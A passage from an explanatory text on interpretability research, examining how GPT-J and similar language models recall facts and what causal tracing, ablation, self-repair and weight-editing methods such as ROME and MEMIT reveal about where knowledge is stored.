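Direct attribution misses those early neurons because they act at the number tokens. Their output vectors look like nonsense when read as words, but after an attention layer transforms them, they favour words such as "three" and "triple". GPT-J has similar neurons. Removing 1,228 of them lowered its accuracy by 83.4%, and removing 4,272 lowered it by 100%.

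### Where GPT-J gets a fact about the subject

Recalling a fact also depends on feed-forward layers at earlier token positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using the 48-layer GPT-2 and GPT-J, which they tested on 1,199 prompts that it completes correctly.

They first measured how much the state at the last subject token reveals about the subject. They read that state with the logit lens, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated what share of them appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the top tokens after layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". On average, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 11.5% for the average of the subject's token embeddings.

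To find out which layers add these attributes, they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward layers at the last subject token, then did the same with ten attention layers. In GPT-2, zeroing the early feed-forward layers reduced the share of attributes by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention. For GPT-J, they report a similar pattern at layer 22 but give no percentages. Ten layers are over a third of GPT-J's feed-forward layers, so this test can't identify a single decisive layer. The comparison with attention is more informative because both tests zero the same number of layers.

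Geva and colleagues then stopped the last position from attending to the subject, in windows of five layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Part of that drop came from blocking attention to the first token of the prompt, which harms the prediction whatever the token is. When they left the first token accessible, the largest drop was about 40%. Information from the other words in the prompt reached the last position earlier than information from the subject.

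Finally, they looked for layers whose output at the last position ranked the answer above every other token. The table shows how often this happened in at least one layer of GPT-J:

| Output at the last position | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Attention | 76.7% |
| Attention, without access to the subject | 27.8% |
| Attention, with access only to the subject | 45.6% |
| Feed-forward layers | 41% |

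From these results, they proposed a three-step account of recall. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes to the vector at the last subject token. Information about the question then moves from the rest of the prompt, such as "plays the sport of", to the last position. Attention in the upper layers uses that information to select the right attribute and copy it there. In 39.3% of the cases where attention ranked the answer first in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head already linked a subject token to the answer, so attention may itself supply part of the fact.

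The 41% counts only cases where the answer ranks first, so feed-forward layers at the last position may contribute to more answers than that. For example, a layer could add 4 to the logit of " basketball" while adding 5 to that of " sports". On this account, though, the feed-forward layers most necessary for recalling Jordan's sport may be early ones at "Jordan", so an ablation study of a factual prompt should cover that position as well as "of".

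### Rank and probability in memorised idioms

The choice of measure can also change which layers seem necessary. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, studied phrases such as "there's no such thing as a free lunch". A model that gives the last word of such a phrase has probably memorised it. They took 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium completes correctly and zeroed either the ten neurons with the largest updates in each layer or all the others, in up to three consecutive layers at a time.

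In layers 2 to 10, the removal typically pushed the right word down by more than 20 places. Removing the smaller updates in layers 2 to 4 pushed it down by about 60 places, and either kind of removal in layer 1 pushed it down by more than 6,000. In layers 11 to 24, the right word stayed in first place, but its probability fell by up to 33%. Haviv and colleagues conclude that the early layers bring the word to first place and the later layers increase the model's confidence in it.

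Switching off the upper layers leaves the answer unchanged but changes its probability a good deal, so it is worth recording the probability as well as the answer, along with the logits of the target and a rival token.

Haviv and colleagues didn't test GPT-J. They also chose neurons by the size of their updates, which often misses the ones that promote the answer, so their experiment is better evidence about layers than about individual neurons that promote it.

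### Moving an update to a new prompt

If a layer's output promotes an answer in one prompt, it might do so in another. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this on GPT-2 medium in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. When the model answered a question about the capital of Poland, the logit lens showed "Poland" in first place until feed-forward layer 20 replaced it with "Warsaw". They saved that layer's output and used it in place of the feed-forward outputs of layers 19 to 24 on a new prompt, which repeated a few random words and the name of another country.

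When the prompt contained "China", the saved output promoted "Beijing". Across all countries, the right capital rose from about tenth place to third on average, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. A saved output that capitalises words put the right answer first in 53.5% of cases, and one that forms past tenses did so in 7.8%. Merullo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, where capitalising words worked well too, but the effects on capital cities and past tenses were weaker.

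Because one vector can produce both "Warsaw" and "Beijing", it probably promotes capitals in general, while the rest of the state determines which capital the model outputs. Measuring " Warsaw" against another capital would test this.

They also removed feed-forward layers, starting from the top of the network, on two versions of the same tasks. The model had to recall or transform the answer in one version and could copy it from the prompt in the other. In BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, removing 24 feed-forward layers lowered accuracy on a task about the colours of objects by 73% when the model had to capitalise the colour, but by only 17% when it could copy the word. The same contrast appeared in all six models, including GPT-J. The copying version is a control that shows removing these layers doesn't simply break the model.

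### When later layers compensate

A small ablation effect doesn't prove that a layer's contribution was small. McGrath and colleagues measured the ablation effect and direct contribution of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. In most layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be larger, since removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and may also harm later layers.

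To find out why, they recalculated every layer's direct contribution after each ablation. When they removed an attention layer that promoted the answer, a later attention layer often promoted it more. They named this the Hydra effect. The late feed-forward layers, which normally suppressed the most likely token, also suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

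Suppose layer 21 of GPT-J contributes +4.0 to the logit of " basketball" and we remove it. The attention output of layer 24 then rises from +0.5 to +2.0, and feed-forward layer 28 goes from −3.0 to −1.7. These changes restore 1.5 and 1.3, or 70% of the lost 4.0, so the logit falls by only 1.2. Anyone relying on the ablation alone would badly underestimate what layer 21 adds in the normal run.

In this example, the trough at layer 28 is partly a response to the peak at layer 21. If removing an earlier promoter shrinks a later trough, the later layer is probably responding to the token's high score rather than to separate evidence against basketball. Recalculating the whole layer curve after an ablation is therefore much more informative than recording only the final logit, and it needs no extra forward pass.

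Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect on ordinary text, removing single attention heads from several model families. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed part's direct contribution

which is −1.2 − (−4.0), or 2.8, in the example. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation. An average over prompts can therefore hide cases with no compensation and cases with too much.

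By a rough measure, the change in σ alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, without any other layer compensating. Much of the remaining repair often came from a few neurons that suppressed the token less once the head was switched off. These neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

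It is unclear why models compensate. McGrath and colleagues ruled out the explanation that models learn to do so from dropout (switching off random units during training), because their model was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some self-repair is a side effect of putting the model in a state that never normally occurs.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that layers also counteract each other when nothing has been removed. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The vectors added by neighbouring layers typically had a cosine similarity between −0.15 and −0.3. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

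If layer 21 adds 4 to the target's logit and layer 22 subtracts 1 in response, removing layer 21 also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and they didn't test GPT-J. To check GPT-J, one can add each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs, then compute the cosine similarity between the sums for each of the 27 pairs of neighbouring layers.

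No later layer can compensate for the removal of GPT-J's last feed-forward layer, layer 28, because its output goes straight to the final normalisation. If removing it changes the logit by an unexpected amount, the cause must be σ or the choice of replacement.

### Comparing the direct score with the ablation

| Direct contribution | Target's logit after ablation | Likely explanation | Useful next step |
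|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Falls by about as much | The layer promotes the token, and little replaces it | Compare with removing other layers |
| Positive | Falls by much more | Later layers also rely on the output, or the model is broken | Test unrelated prompts |
| Positive | Hardly changes | Later layers compensate, or the replacement promotes the token too | Recalculate the layer curve after the ablation |
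| Positive | Rises | Later layers overcompensate, σ has shrunk, or the replacement promotes the token more | Hold σ fixed and try more replacements |
| Near zero | Falls | The layer helps later promoters, or acts through σ | See which later contributions fell |
| Near zero | Rises | The layer helps later suppressors, or acts through σ | See which later contributions rose |
| Near zero | Hardly changes | The layer probably matters little here, unless another can replace it | Remove several layers together |
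| Negative | Rises by about as much | The layer suppresses the token, and little replaces it | Check whether it suppresses rivals equally |
| Negative | Hardly changes | Later layers suppress the token instead, or the replacement suppresses it too | Compare zeroing with other replacements |
| Negative | Falls | The layer helps later promoters more than it suppresses the token directly, or the model is broken | Recalculate the layer curve and test unrelated prompts |

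## What a layer curve shows about where knowledge is stored

Whether a peak at layer 6 shows that GPT-J stores the fact there depends on what "stored" means. The word can mean several things, and good evidence for one of them may be weak evidence for another.

### Four meanings of "stored"

The claim that GPT-J stores Michael Jordan's sport in feed-forward layer 6 could mean any of the following:

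| Claim | Measurement that tests it |
|---|---|
| The state after layer 6 carries the information | Restoring that state in a corrupted run |
| Layer 6 writes the information | Direct attribution at the last position; at "Jordan", comparing the state with and without the layer's output |
| GPT-J needs layer 6's weights to give the answer | Switching the layer off, or swapping in weights from a model that never learned the fact |
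| Changing layer 6's weights changes the answer | Editing the weights |

A fact that one layer writes can remain in the states of many later layers. If layer 6 writes the sport into the vector at "Jordan" and no later layer erases it, all 23 states from layer 6 to layer 28 contain it.

A layer can also write the information without being necessary, because layer 9 may write it again. Layer 1 is probably necessary for almost every prediction, even if it writes nothing about basketball.

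Editing is the least direct test of where knowledge is stored, because it shows what a layer can do with new weights, which may be largely unrelated to what the layer did with its original ones.

### Editing GPT-J's early and middle layers

Evidence for storage in the early-to-middle feed-forward layers comes from causal tracing and editing. Tracing pointed to layers 4 to 9 at the last subject token, and researchers changed GPT-J's answers by editing the weights in those layers.

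ROME edits a single layer, by default layer 6 in GPT-J. It changes the layer's second matrix, V, which turns the coefficients of the 16,384 neurons into the layer's output:

V′ = V + abᵀ

The edit changes the layer's output at a token by (b · c)a, where c is the list of coefficients at that token. ROME chooses a and b so that the output at "Jordan" leads the model to answer, say, " baseball". It keeps b · c small on ordinary text so the edit has little effect elsewhere.

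MEMIT spreads many edits over layers 4 to 9:

1. For each fact, it uses gradient descent to find a vector that produces the new answer when added to the state after layer 9 at the last subject token.
2. It changes layer 4's second matrix to supply a sixth of that vector.
3. It recomputes the activations, changes layer 5 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and continues in the same way up to layer 9.

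Each layer's change is the solution to a least-squares problem:

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of K contains the neuron coefficients for one new fact, and the matching column of R contains the output still missing for that fact. C summarises the coefficients on ordinary text, which stand in for the associations the layer already stores. A larger C protects those associations more but makes the new ones less exact.

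Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT by adding 10,000 real-world facts to GPT-J. They measured efficacy as how often the model's top choice is the new answer, and the paraphrase score as how often this holds for reworded prompts. Specificity is the model's accuracy on unrelated facts.

| | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |
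| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |

Six layers can therefore store thousands of facts with almost no damage to unrelated ones. But GPT-J got nearly three quarters of these facts wrong before the edits. For those, MEMIT mostly added answers the model couldn't give before. The result is therefore better evidence of what the layers can store than of where GPT-J stores the facts it learned in training.

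A second test replaced true answers with false ones. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% with reworded prompts. The edits did more damage to answers about similar subjects, for which the true answer was the more probable one in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5%. Meng and colleagues had difficulty changing an athlete's sport with every editing method they tried.

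MEMIT's edits are also narrower than the facts they are meant to change, since "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. MEMIT changes the model's response to a particular name, so even a perfect edit wouldn't show that MEMIT had found the one place where GPT-J stores the fact.

For editing to show where facts are stored, edits should work better in the layers that tracing identifies than in other layers. This should also hold for individual facts. For example, a fact whose tracing curve peaks at layer 17 should be easier to change there.

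### Comparing tracing and editing for each fact

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, meaning that the right answer appeared in the first 36 tokens of its continuation. For each fact, they built a tracing curve by restoring feed-forward outputs in windows of five layers and keeping the largest effect across token positions at each layer.

They then used ROME to insert a false answer, editing one layer at a time and trying nine different layers. They measured success with a rewrite score:

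[p(false answer after edit) − p(false answer before)] / [1 − p(false answer before)]

A score of 1 means that the false answer's probability rose all the way to 1.

Many of the facts had their tracing peak outside layers 4 to 9, including at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. Some of the early cases are ambiguous, because a five-layer window centred on layer 3 includes layers 4 and 5, which MEMIT edits. The peaks at layers 16 to 20 are clearer, since their windows don't overlap with layers 4 to 9.

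At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13. Facts with a strong effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores (R²) they could predict:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Edit layer | 0.947 |
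| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Once the edit layer is known, the tracing effect explains only another 0.1% of the variance.

The figure of 0.947 is mostly due to layer 28, and the other layers tested are about equally good places to edit. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except layer 28. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the average at layer 28 was close to zero. This is expected because ROME changes the output at the last subject token, and no attention layer remains after layer 28 to carry that change to the last position.

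The edit layer therefore mainly separates one layer where this kind of edit can't work from eight where it nearly always does. With so many scores near the maximum, no measurement could have predicted much of the remaining variation, so the low R² for tracing is weaker evidence than it looks. The more important result is the high scores themselves. ROME can change an answer from almost any layer, whether or not tracing points there, so its success at layer 6 is weak evidence that the knowledge is stored there.

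Measures with more room to vary gave a similar result. For ROME's scores on reworded prompts, the edit layer alone gave an R² of 0.279, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.303. For the original rewrite score under ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, adding the tracing effect raised R² from 0.756 to 0.758.

Hase and colleagues also checked whether their facts were spread over too many layers. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and the tracing effect added only 0.2%. Using the effect at the last subject token, as ROME's design suggests, didn't help either.

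Hase and colleagues also tried an ablation in place of causal tracing. They zeroed the feed-forward outputs at the subject and measured how much of the answer's probability this removed. The size of the drop was again nearly unrelated to edit success, so the layers that matter most to an answer aren't reliably the best ones to edit.

### Making the edit more like tracing

Hase and colleagues suspected that the relationship might be missing because causal tracing restores the right answer while a ROME edit inserts a wrong one, so they tried four other editing tasks. The table shows R² for fine-tuning five adjacent layers, which can match the five layers restored in tracing. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

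| Task | Aim of the edit | Edit layer alone | With tracing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model's answer to the noisy prompt more likely | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely with noise on the subject | 0.634 | 0.666 |

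Fact Forcing most closely resembles tracing and shows the strongest relationship, but the tracing effect still explains only another 3.2% of the variance, and only 0.3% with ROME. Fact Amplification also raises the probability of the right answer but shows a weaker relationship, so Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to Fact Forcing's noisy input. Even for Fact Forcing, they found it better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

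Fact Erasure can make "Spain" less likely without deleting anything, because a layer can add a vector that lowers the score of "Spain" while the weights that produce the answer stay unchanged. The result for Fact Erasure is perhaps the most surprising, since deleting a fact would seem to require finding it.

### How an edit can succeed in the wrong layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 4 to 9 write information at "Jordan" that eventually adds 6 to the logit of " basketball". An edit to layer 13 could write a vector at the same token that eventually adds 12 to the logit of " baseball". The answer would change even though the weights in layers 4 to 9 stayed the same.

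They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They see a difficulty in earlier work, which found that rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage. This suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. Lad and colleagues later found that GPT-2 and Pythia usually keep most of their accuracy when neighbouring layers swap places, which makes the hypothesis easier to accept.

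*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) proposes a more specific mechanism. In a GPT-J feed-forward layer, 16,384 neurons feed into only 4,096 outputs, so at least 12,288 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Activity along these directions can still differ between a prompt about Michael Jordan and one about a tennis player, and an edit can use that difference.

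An example with two directions, x and y, shows how this works. Suppose that activity along x is 2 for Jordan and −2 for the tennis player, but has no effect on the matrix's output. Activity along y would promote " basketball", but it is 0 for both athletes. Setting the tennis player's activity along the diagonal between x and y to Jordan's value moves the tennis player from (−2, 0) to (0, 2). Activity along y is now 2, so the layer promotes " basketball", which it did for neither athlete before.

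Of x and y, only x distinguishes the athletes, and only y affects the output. The intervention changed the answer by connecting the two, so the changed answer doesn't by itself show that the layer represents an athlete's sport along the diagonal direction.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Changing a layer's neuron activity along one carefully chosen direction could switch the model's answer to that of another fact. But replacing all of that layer's neuron activity had a negligible effect, which is hard to explain if the layer supplied the answer.

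They then approximated ROME edits by interventions along a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, in the paper's numbering, the approximations were very similar to the edits. When they removed the part of each direction that has no effect through the original matrix, all the rewrite scores fell below 0.001. ROME edits therefore seem to detect the subject largely from activity that had no effect before the edit, so they create a new connection instead of correcting an old one.

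Makelov and colleagues point out that this doesn't make ROME a bad editing method, because an edit is supposed to change the model. But we can't infer from the edit that the edited layer held the fact. They didn't test GPT-J, but its feed-forward layers also have four neurons for each output number, so the mechanism could work there too.

One way to test whether editing shows where a model stores something is to edit random places just as carefully. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama. They started with the 16 attention heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Editing these heads with a standard method improved the model's answers much more than editing 16 random heads.

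The difference between chosen and random heads disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set. Editing random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning throughout the model. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the full fine-tuning, although none was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

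The same control would be useful for GPT-J, although truthfulness in attention heads is a different matter from facts in feed-forward layers. Suppose MEMIT scores 97% when it edits layers 4 to 9. The control would be to tune it for six other layers, such as 13 to 18, and measure its score again. If it scored 96%, its success in layers 4 to 9 wouldn't be evidence that GPT-J stores the facts there.

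### Tracing as a map of activations

One can defend causal tracing by saying that it locates information in activations and was never meant as a guide to weights. Hase and colleagues largely accept this. In their view, tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model runs, and editing shows where changing the weights is most effective. The two methods can identify different layers without either being wrong.

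The defence works for the tracing results themselves, since editing results can't change what information the activations at "Jordan" carry. Tracing was also a useful guide to token position, since ROME works better on average when it targets the last subject token than when it targets another.

However, Meng and colleagues did use tracing as a guide to weights, since they chose which layers to edit on the basis of tracing experiments. The defence also leaves out much of what people usually mean by storage, because activations exist only while the model processes a prompt, and knowledge that lasts between prompts has to be in the weights. A tracing curve is evidence about those weights only when combined with further tests, such as freezing or removing feed-forward layers.

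### Average curves and single facts

Meng and colleagues chose layers 4 to 9 from an average curve, and such a curve can peak at a layer where few of the individual facts do. In this invented example with ten facts, the numbers are restoration effects in percentage points:

| | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four facts | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Each of two facts | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Each of another four facts | 0 | 7 | 10 |
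| Average of all ten | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.0 |

The average peaks clearly at layer 8, but only two of the ten facts peak there, so it would be wrong to say that the model typically stores a fact in layer 8. Layer 8 is still a sensible choice for someone who can edit only one layer and wants one that matters for as many facts as possible.

A few large effects can also dominate the average. Suppose one fact has an effect of 80 points at layer 6 and none at layer 17, while nine others have an effect of 5 points at layer 17 and none at layer 6. The average is 8 points at layer 6 and 4.5 at layer 17, so the curve peaks at layer 6 because of a single fact. Measuring the fraction restored for each fact, as Hase and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

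Counting the peaks of individual facts, as in the histogram by Hase and colleagues, has the opposite weakness and probably makes the facts look more scattered than they are. If a fact's effect is 30% at layer 6 and 31% at layer 17, the histogram counts it only at layer 17, though another sample of noise might move it to layer 6. For GPT-J, it would help to show the average curve along with a sample of curves for individual facts, and to count only the facts whose effect is clearly larger outside layers 4 to 9 than inside them.

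### Swapping weights instead of activations

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) swaps weights instead of restoring outputs, because a restored output may only pass on information that earlier layers retrieved. The method fine-tunes a copy of a model on new facts, then runs the original with the fine-tuned weights at only some token positions or in only some components. The rest of the computation runs normally, and the swap doesn't overwrite what earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

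The experiments used Llama 3, Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 1.1. Each model learned from about 10,000 short texts containing made-up facts about which actors had starred together. It was then given one actor's name and the start of a sentence about a co-star, and passed if the co-star's name was among its top five predictions.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token nearly matched the fully fine-tuned model, while using them everywhere else gave almost no correct answers. In some models and sentence types, one of the two positions alone was enough. The new weights could add the fact while the model processed the actor's name, or retrieve it just before the answer.

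Nief and colleagues then looked at which weights matter at the last token. To separate the effect of learning the facts from that of general practice with such sentences, they started from a model trained on similar sentences that hadn't taught it the tested facts. In Gemma and Llama 3, adding two sets of weights from the model that had learned the facts recovered most of that model's performance. These were the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs and the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network.

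In GPT-J, the last quarter would be layers 22 to 28, far from the layers that MEMIT edits. But retrieval at the last token was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama 3. Since Pythia shares GPT-J's parallel design and training text, GPT-J may well behave more like Pythia. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may also be stored in different places from facts that appeared many times in the model's original training data.

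This experiment is the closest of those described here to a direct test of which weights a model needs for a fact. It requires a copy of the model from before it learned the fact, so it is hard to apply to Michael Jordan's sport. One could still fine-tune GPT-J on new facts, swap weights between the original and fine-tuned models, and compare the layers where swapping matters most with the peaks of a tracing curve for the same facts.

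### Different circuits for different inputs

Suppose the layer curve for athletes' sports peaks at layer 8 and the one for capital cities at layer 17. Recent work on circuits shows why this difference may not mean that GPT-J stores the two kinds of fact in different places or recalls them by different methods.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model has to predict "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed sample. They used an automated method to search for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that could do the task. Three searches for each model and type of input produced 75 circuits.

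Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band also helped on other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within the same band also gave different circuits. The likely explanation is that several sets of connections can do the same job, and small differences in the input affect which set the search keeps.

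The tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or giving a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In the six models where ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, the circuits differed in both structure and what they could do.

Some variation between prompts may still be meaningful. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt, using sentences like the ones about John and Mary. The circuits fell into groups, apparently by how the sentence was worded. Copying is also a much simpler task than recalling facts, and the largest Pythia model in the main study had only 1.4 billion parameters.

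One can test whether GPT-J relies on different layers for sports and capitals by switching off each peak layer on both kinds of prompt. It probably does if switching off layer 8 harms performance on sports prompts much more than on capitals prompts, and switching off layer 17 does the reverse. If switching off either layer harms both about equally, the different peaks aren't good evidence that it does.
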